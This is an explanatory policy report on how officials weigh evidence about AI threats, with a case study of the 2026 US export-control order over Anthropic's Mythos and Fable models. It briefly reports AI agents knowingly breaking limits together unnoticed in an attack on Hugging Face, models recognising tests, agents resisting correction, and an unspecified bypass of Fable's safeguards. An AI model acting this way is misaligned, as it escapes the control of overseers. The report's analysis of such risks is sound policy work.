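A randomly chosen group first spent about two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier participants. Their average score was 0.274, better than the others' 0.291. That is a good improvement for two minutes of reading, but still worse than answering 50% every time. These were also quick survey answers, and in an earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, the analysts were underconfident.

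Officials may not take account of a range just because a briefing includes it. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) reports experiments run with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, in which policymakers changed their beliefs more after good news than after bad news and paid relatively little attention to confidence intervals. A briefer can address this by explaining what the ends of the range mean. In the hospital example, she could say that at the low end, AI adds only about one closure every five years.

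Officials also care where evidence comes from. Nakajima (2021) found that American education officials preferred larger studies and studies from places like their own, but did not prefer experiments to observational studies. The People Lab's *What policymakers want* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that local relevance can matter as much as rigour. The minister may therefore take more notice of the survey of her own hospitals than of UK AISI's test, even though the two measure different things.

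There is good evidence that a briefing can change policy when the advice is simple. *How Research Affects Policy* describes a field experiment with 1,818 Brazilian mayors, some of whom were invited to a talk on research into reminder letters for taxpayers. Informing mayors about this research made their towns 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters. Few measures against AI threats are as cheap or as well tested as reminder letters.

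In *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments*, policymakers accepted evidence that a widely used programme didn't work, but wanted fewer experiments afterwards. A tester who brings bad news about a model may likewise find it harder to get the next test approved.

The evidence on expert testimony is weaker. García Martínez says parliamentarians take the risk of extinction more seriously when she starts by showing them a list of famous scientists and company heads who have warned of it. One in three of those she met publicly supported her group's campaign. But nobody ran the same meetings without the list, so we can't tell how much the list helped. The parliamentarians she met were also probably more receptive than their colleagues, since they had agreed to a meeting.

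### Who gains if the official believes it

British ministers hear far more from the AI industry than from anyone else. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza, reports 8.7 industry voices for every non-industry voice at the science and technology department's meetings about AI between late 2024 and the end of 2025. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had 37 meetings with the department, compared with 28 for everyone outside the industry combined. Members of a community that works with ControlAI wrote the assessment, and they argue for giving the group more money. But their count comes from official disclosures, so readers can check it.

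A company may call its model dangerous to impress investors or call it safe to keep regulators away, so officials can't correct for the bias just by assuming that every company exaggerates. One respondent in the survey of security specialists complained that AI companies "keep saying 'everything is possible'" although their models fail drastically in national security work.

García Martínez answers the charge of hype by noting that Hinton left Google to speak about the risks, and that some company staff were willing to give up millions of dollars to do the same. This is decent evidence that they were sincere, but it doesn't show that they were right.

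Campaigners have interests too, since their money and influence depend on people taking the threat seriously. García Martínez advises against pitches dense with technical detail, because parliamentarians need to be able to repeat the argument. Leaving out the detail probably makes a pitch more persuasive, but it also gives the listener less to check. The listener can ask which of the famous signatories have worked on the particular threat being discussed.

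Contractors' conflicts of interest are easy to overlook because contractors often appear as neutral technical experts. A firm that tests models for an AI company may want another contract from it, and a security firm may sell the remedy for the threat it describes. In the hospital example, the minister should know whether the person who estimated the repair team's effect expects to run the team.

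Before relying on outside advice, an official should ask who paid for the work, who could change the text, and what the adviser gains if the official accepts the advice. A conflict of interest doesn't make a claim false, but an official with time to check only one or two claims should start with those that both favour the adviser and affect the decision.

Agreement among experts means little if the organisers invited people who already agreed. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* objected that the group was "heavily selected for belief alignment". The person who replied conceded that this was fair for an event focused on existential risk.

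### Track records, repeat tests and second teams

AI progress has often been faster than experts expected. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But forecasters overestimated how well novices would do in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, so someone who has predicted test scores well may still misjudge what people can do with AI.

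An agency can score an adviser's past forecasts if they included dates and probabilities. Suppose one expert gave each of ten events a 90% chance, another gave each 60%, and six of them happened. The first expert's Brier score would be 0.33 and the second's 0.24. Lower scores are better, so the expert who sounded less certain did better. But ten forecasts are too few to rank people reliably, and nobody has a track record of forecasting AI catastrophes.

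If a claim depends on a test, someone without a stake in the result should repeat the test, as CAISI did for DeepSeek's claims about V4 Pro. How practical this is depends on the threat. A second team with access to UK AISI's Zero Energy range could repeat the test there dozens of times for less than the price of a car, but repeating the laboratory trial would take months and about 150 more volunteers. If there is no time for a repeat, a second team can at least read the full records of the first test.

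A second team can also argue the opposite case. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* shows why this might help. For some questions, half the officials estimated the chance that a statement was true and half estimated the chance that its opposite was true. The two averages should have added up to 100%, but they came to 110%, and they exceeded 100% on 244 of 280 questions. Officials apparently find it easier to think of reasons why a statement is true than why it is false. If a briefing estimates the chance that at least one hospital will have to turn away ambulances, the agency could ask a separate group how likely it is that none will.

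The second team should also look for other explanations of the evidence. In 2002, American analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to enrich uranium. There was also evidence that the tubes were for ordinary rockets, which they were. A team assigned to argue for the rocket explanation would have been harder to ignore than a footnote. The second team should come from a different office, since discussion among people who already agree can make their views more extreme. The evidence for second teams is indirect, and no published trial seems to have tested them on AI threats.

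Even the good hospital briefing has a mistake that a second team should catch. The analysts' range of 45–80% is much too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty about AI. The rate of closures without AI is also uncertain. Based on only two closures in five years, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 1.4 a year, which means a 5% to 76% chance of at least one closure in a year.

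### When the experts really disagree

Some experts expect AI to cause a catastrophe soon, while others see it as an ordinary technology with manageable risks. A briefing should present each side's case in a form that its supporters would accept. Averaging the two sides' estimates would produce a number that neither side believes.

Those who expect a catastrophe argue that companies are building agents to pursue long tasks with less and less supervision. Nobody can read an agent's aims from its weights, so developers have to rely on tests, which models increasingly recognise. In the attack on Hugging Face, agents knowingly broke limits together, and OpenAI noticed only after it was over. Abilities are growing within months, faster than laws, which take years. Engineers can learn from a bridge collapse, but people may get no second chance with a system that can resist correction. On this view,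 the lack of a catastrophe so far is little reassurance, and waiting for proof means acting too late. PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence* reports that Stuart Russell told members of the European Parliament that "we are on a trajectory towards a loss of control".

People who see AI as an ordinary technology reply that a model has no power until someone connects it to money, machines or networks, and that people can set limits at each connection. Organisations adopt new tools slowly, partly because the tools are unreliable, which leaves time to learn from smaller accidents. Repairs, backups, checks on DNA orders and limits on access all help, regardless of the model's goals. The attack on Hugging Face ended when the company cut off the agents' access, and a correct set-up would have prevented Anthropic's three incidents. Rescorla's advice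 to assume that a model will misbehave, and to limit the damage it can do, fits this view. Drastic measures also have drawbacks, such as leaving AI in the hands of a few companies or depriving defenders of good tools. Several of the surveyed specialists rejected human-level AI as a basis for policy.

| Where they disagree | Catastrophe soon | Ordinary technology | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
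| Will agents resist correction? | Increasingly, as they get better at long tasks | Rarely, and ordinary controls will hold | Realistic shutdown tests on unreleased models |
| Will there be a usable warning? | Perhaps not | Yes, because smaller accidents come first | Whether the fixes made after the 2026 incidents work |
| How quickly will people hand over control? | As quickly as competition pushes them | As slowly as they adopt other technology | Counts of agents that can act without approval |

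The surveyed specialists split evenly on warnings. Asked whether reliable signs would come before human-level AI, 39% were confident and 39% were sceptical.

The briefer should then say which options depend on who is right. Both sides could support incident reporting, shutdown drills and limits on what AI agents can access. A halt to training the largest models makes sense mainly to people who expect a catastrophe, so an official considering a halt has to judge which side is right.

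Part of the disagreement is over how much risk is worth taking, which better evidence won't settle. When the specialists were asked how much catastrophic risk society should accept for the benefits of leading in AI, 35% said less than 1%, while 12% would accept 20% or more. Experts can tell a minister how large they think the risk is, but they have no special authority on how much of it the public should bear.

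## The 2026 dispute over Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models

On June 12, 2026, the US government issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models from all customers worldwide. Officials had heard only the day before that researchers had found a way around one model's safeguards. They had to judge the danger of this bypass seven weeks before the government finished its voluntary testing framework.

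Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and gave access only to selected organisations. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 followed in June and are the same underlying model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Fable 5 had safeguards and was available to anyone, while Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards removed and went to a limited group.

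| Date, 2026 | What officials knew, and from whom | Who interpreted it | What they decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic said Mythos Preview was dangerously good at finding and exploiting flaws | Mainly the Treasury | To call in the heads of the largest banks |
| Late April | Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more organisations access | White House officials | To oppose the plan |
| Around May | Anthropic submitted a list of 111 organisations, then disclosed about 50 more | The Pentagon, CIA and NSA, among others | To approve the 111, and to consider export controls over the rest |
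| June 9 | Anthropic had given notice that it would release Fable 5 | Unclear | Not to object, according to Anthropic's side |
| June 11–12 | Amazon reported a way round Fable's safeguards | The Treasury, White House and Commerce Department | To impose export controls |
| June 30 | Anthropic's staff had been in talks with officials for two weeks | The Commerce Department | To lift the controls |

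### From a limited release to a voluntary order

Anthropic called its limited release Project Glasswing. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the project began with 12 American technology and financial firms, and that Anthropic added about 40 more after consulting US security agencies. The firms were to find and repair flaws in their own software before hackers found them.

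The Treasury led the government's response, largely because attacks using Mythos could threaten the financial system. Horizon reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice President JD Vance questioned the heads of major technology companies about model security before the announcement. Bessent met the bank chiefs on the day of the announcement. This was quick and sensible, since banks need time to repair their systems. But the Treasury was new to AI, and at that point it presumably knew about the model mainly from Anthropic.

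The civilian testing centre, CAISI, could have helped check what Anthropic said, but it lost its new director, Collin Burns, that month. *White House Opposes Anthropic's Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, says top White House officials had not known about his appointment. They did not want anyone from a leading AI company in a job that involved working closely with such companies.

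In late April, Anthropic proposed raising the number of organisations with access to Mythos from about 50 to about 120. White House officials objected on security grounds. Some also worried that Anthropic didn't have enough computing power to serve so many users without slowing the government's work with the model. The government was therefore judging the release while competing with other users for that computing power.

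The security concern was reasonable. Giving more organisations access can get more software repaired, but it also makes a leak more likely. If each organisation had a 1% chance of leaking access (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak would be about 40% with 50 organisations and 80% with 160. Anthropic was already investigating possible unauthorised access in April.

Officials later approved a list of 111 organisations. According to The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, a Washington Post story based on anonymous officials, Anthropic then disclosed that roughly 50 others already had access, and took days to name them. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China, and Anthropic quickly cut off its access. A person close to Anthropic denies that Anthropic withheld the name, and the company that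 press reports identified as the recipient says there is no basis for linking it to China.

The Pentagon, CIA and NSA wanted to use export controls at this point, but others in the administration thought that was too drastic. The White House was also arguing over what became Executive Order 14409. Horizon says the National Cyber Director's office reportedly led much of the drafting, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles pushed for a voluntary approach, and David Sacks intervened to delay an earlier version. Trump said he did not want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The slimmed-down order he signed on June 2 disclaimed any mandatory licensing, but ten days later his administration required a licence for two models.

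### June 11 and 12

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found the weakness while testing Fable 5 and promptly told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a scheduled call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Bessent, which he did that day. Herrera and Nolan add that Jassy stressed his concern about the cyber abilities of all frontier models, including those from other companies.

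Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports an official's claim that the administration spent hours early the next day, Friday, trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both models but no details of the threat. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

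### What the two sides dispute

The main technical dispute is over how much the weakness let people do. Anthropic said it was a narrow way around the safeguards and exposed only minor, previously known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any bypass. Administration officials gave a much more alarming account in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, saying that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full cyber abilities of the stronger model.

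Axios reports that at least five other companies called officials, but not that they ran their own tests. Six separate tests would be strong evidence, but if all six companies called about the same report, their calls would be little better than one. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and thought the government's response went far beyond what was in it, though she received the report from Anthropic. None of these accounts describes a government team repeating Amazon's test before the letter went out.

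The two sides also disagree about how Anthropic behaved. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks said that Amodei refused to fix the flaw or pull the model, while Anthropic's side says it never refused to fix anything. They also disagree about whether Amodei was reachable. An official told Fox Business that the company said he was at a wellness retreat, but a source close to Anthropic said there was no retreat and that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

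Officials also said Anthropic had failed to "honor" the June order, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Anthropic says the government explicitly approved Fable's release. Fox Business reports that officials had told the company the launch would be the order's first test case. Anthropic may have ignored what officials expected of it, but the order was voluntary, and officials had not yet finished the procedure it called for, which they still had about 50 days to write.

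The White House may also have acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). Anthropic says officials did not raise this when discussing Fable and the export controls. The White House told Axios that it had first threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier over such a case, but the person close to Anthropic says the first threat came on June 12.

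Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department under secretary responsible for export controls, later told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that this work belonged elsewhere in the department and named NIST. His answer doesn't establish that NIST tested the weakness before June 12.

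The public record therefore doesn't establish how serious the weakness was, whether Anthropic refused to fix it, or which concern mattered most. The most useful evidence would be Amazon's report, a dated government test of the same weakness, and a written record of who approved Fable's release.

### How a law about exports came to cover a chatbot

Export-control law covers technology as well as physical goods. Under its "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Lawfare explains that the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement immediately, without public consultation, by sending a company an "is informed" letter. Just Security notes that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

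The June 12 letter took the same form, according to the Harvard Law Review. It required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could use either model. Anthropic had no effective way to check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. Even if it could have checked, it would have had to lock out its own foreign employees, some of whom might have been helping to fix the flaw.

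The legal difficulty is that a chip is physically shipped abroad, while a closed model's weights stay on the provider's computers and only its answers are sent abroad. Export-control experts told the Miami Herald that the regulations don't cover this kind of remote access. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the order's legal ground "very shaky", but Lawfare found the legal framework at least plausible on its face.

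One ground given in the letter was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The same section requires interagency review and public notice before the government controls an emerging technology, and members of Congress asked Commerce whether it had followed that process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). The controls lasted only 18 days, probably too short for a court to settle the matter.

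Officials still had clear reasons to use an export-control letter. It takes effect the same day, needs no new law and carries criminal and civil penalties. The June order gave them no comparable power, though it didn't change their existing powers. Several agencies had also been considering export controls for weeks by the time Amazon called.

But an export control was poorly suited to a weakness in Fable's safeguards, because American criminals could exploit the weakness as easily as foreign ones and would have kept their access if Anthropic had been able to check nationality. Export controls fit the concern about China much better. The choice of an export control is therefore some evidence that foreign access mattered to the decision, although officials may have chosen it because it was the only power they could use quickly.

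### Was it prudence, ignorance or the company's secrecy?

The case for prudence is that officials could restore a wrongly withdrawn model within weeks but couldn't undo a serious attack on a payment system. They also had good reason to worry about the model, since its predecessor, Mythos Preview, had taken over UK AISI's simulated company network. Anthropic itself said that someone would probably find a universal bypass eventually. Officials told The Washington Post that they would end the controls if they got a full account of who had received Mythos and stronger protections on Fable.

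This is a better argument for a short pause than for the way officials imposed one. Ninety minutes was hardly enough time to explain the problem to Anthropic's engineers, let alone fix it. Press accounts also say that officials demanded safeguards nobody could bypass, which many security experts think no company can currently build. If so, more time would not have helped Anthropic meet the demand.

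Many security experts support the argument that officials couldn't judge the evidence and overreacted. More than 80 signed an open letter supporting Anthropic within two days. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief and the first signatory, compared the order to a death penalty for speeding. The Cato Institute objected that if strong cyber abilities justified the restrictions, the administration should have restricted similar models from other companies too. An official had told Axios that no other model reached Mythos's level. UK AISI had found in tests that GPT-5.5 was about as good as the first Mythos Preview at attacking a simulated network, but the official may still have been right about the newer Mythos 5.

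However, the government had some means to judge the weakness. Some of the government's best cyber specialists work at the NSA, and Anthropic says US officials took part in testing Fable's safeguards before the launch. Nothing in the record shows that these people examined Amazon's report before their superiors acted on it. The agencies with the most technical skill had also been pressing for controls before Fable came out, so a better test might not have changed their minds.

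The third explanation is that the problem lay in Anthropic's private control of the facts. It fits the dispute over access to Mythos well. Only Anthropic had the full list of recipients, and officials say they learned about 50 of them only after those recipients had access. Anthropic also had the records of Fable's use, so officials could not easily check for themselves whether anyone had exploited the weakness. They first heard of that weakness from Amazon, although Anthropic already knew about it.

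But by June 12 both Amazon and the government had the facts about the weakness itself, and the government could have asked its own specialists or UK AISI to repeat the test. Anthropic had also told officials about the launch in advance. Its secrecy better explains why officials distrusted the company than why they acted so quickly.

Politics could also explain why the order affected only one company. Earlier in the year, after a dispute over military use of its models, the Trump administration had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and told federal agencies to stop using its products. White House officials say that fight was unrelated to the order. But one of them told The Washington Post that the dispute had united officials against a common enemy after they had spent months arguing over Mythos, so it's hard to rule out some hostility.

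On balance, overreaction best explains the decision of June 12, in the sense that officials had expertise and failed to use it. Anthropic's handling of the recipient list made it easier for them to believe the worst. The record doesn't show that the danger was imaginary.

### How it ended

Senior technical staff from Anthropic reached Washington on Sunday, June 14, after virtual meetings over the weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. Later in June, Commerce let some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. On the same day, according to Mayer Brown, another AI developer said that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group of trusted partners. The Anthropic order, which a person familiar with it had called "a de-facto licensing regime", seems to have influenced at least one company that had received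 no letter.

Commerce lifted the controls on June 30. In a notice quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with the company to ensure "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). His statement doesn't reveal whether Anthropic had repaired the weakness, shared its list of recipients or persuaded officials that the danger was small. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the withdrawal letter gives no criteria for reimposing the controls, and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

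### What might have changed each decision

A shared register of everyone with access to Mythos would have helped most in the weeks before the launch. Officials could have questioned the South Korean company before it received the model, and the NSA would have had a weaker case for export controls. Officials seem closest to filling this gap, since they began approving trusted partners for early access in late June. But a register doesn't show how the partners use a model.

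On June 11, the warning went from a chief executive to the Treasury Secretary, neither of whom was likely to know how Fable compared with other models. With a proper reporting channel, Amazon's researchers could have sent their report and evidence directly to government engineers. Hersman calls the improvised response a "pickup game" and proposes her fusion centre partly to prevent another. By December, nobody had announced such a centre, and Emil Michael's early-warning system was still under development.

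A technical team that could repeat Amazon's test within hours is the capacity most likely to have changed the June 12 decision. It would have needed to try the same tasks on Fable and on other public models. If the others had done equally well without a bypass, withdrawing Fable would have protected almost nobody, but if Fable had done far better, officials would have had a much stronger case, which Anthropic might have accepted. The government's testing framework is still secret, so outsiders can't tell whether any team now has this job.

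The two sides also needed an agreed scale for how serious a bypass is. Without one, Anthropic could call the weakness narrow, officials could call it a national security threat, and neither would be clearly wrong. According to Herrera and Nolan, Politico reported in mid-June that the two sides were working on a joint framework for judging future cases. Anything they produced may be among the documents the government has withheld.

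Even with better evidence, officials would have needed a law that let them pause any developer's dangerous model, set a standard of proof and let the company appeal. Anthropic says it supports such a law. No federal law of this kind existed by December, so an official who received a similar report would still have to choose between asking the company to act and sending another export-control letter.
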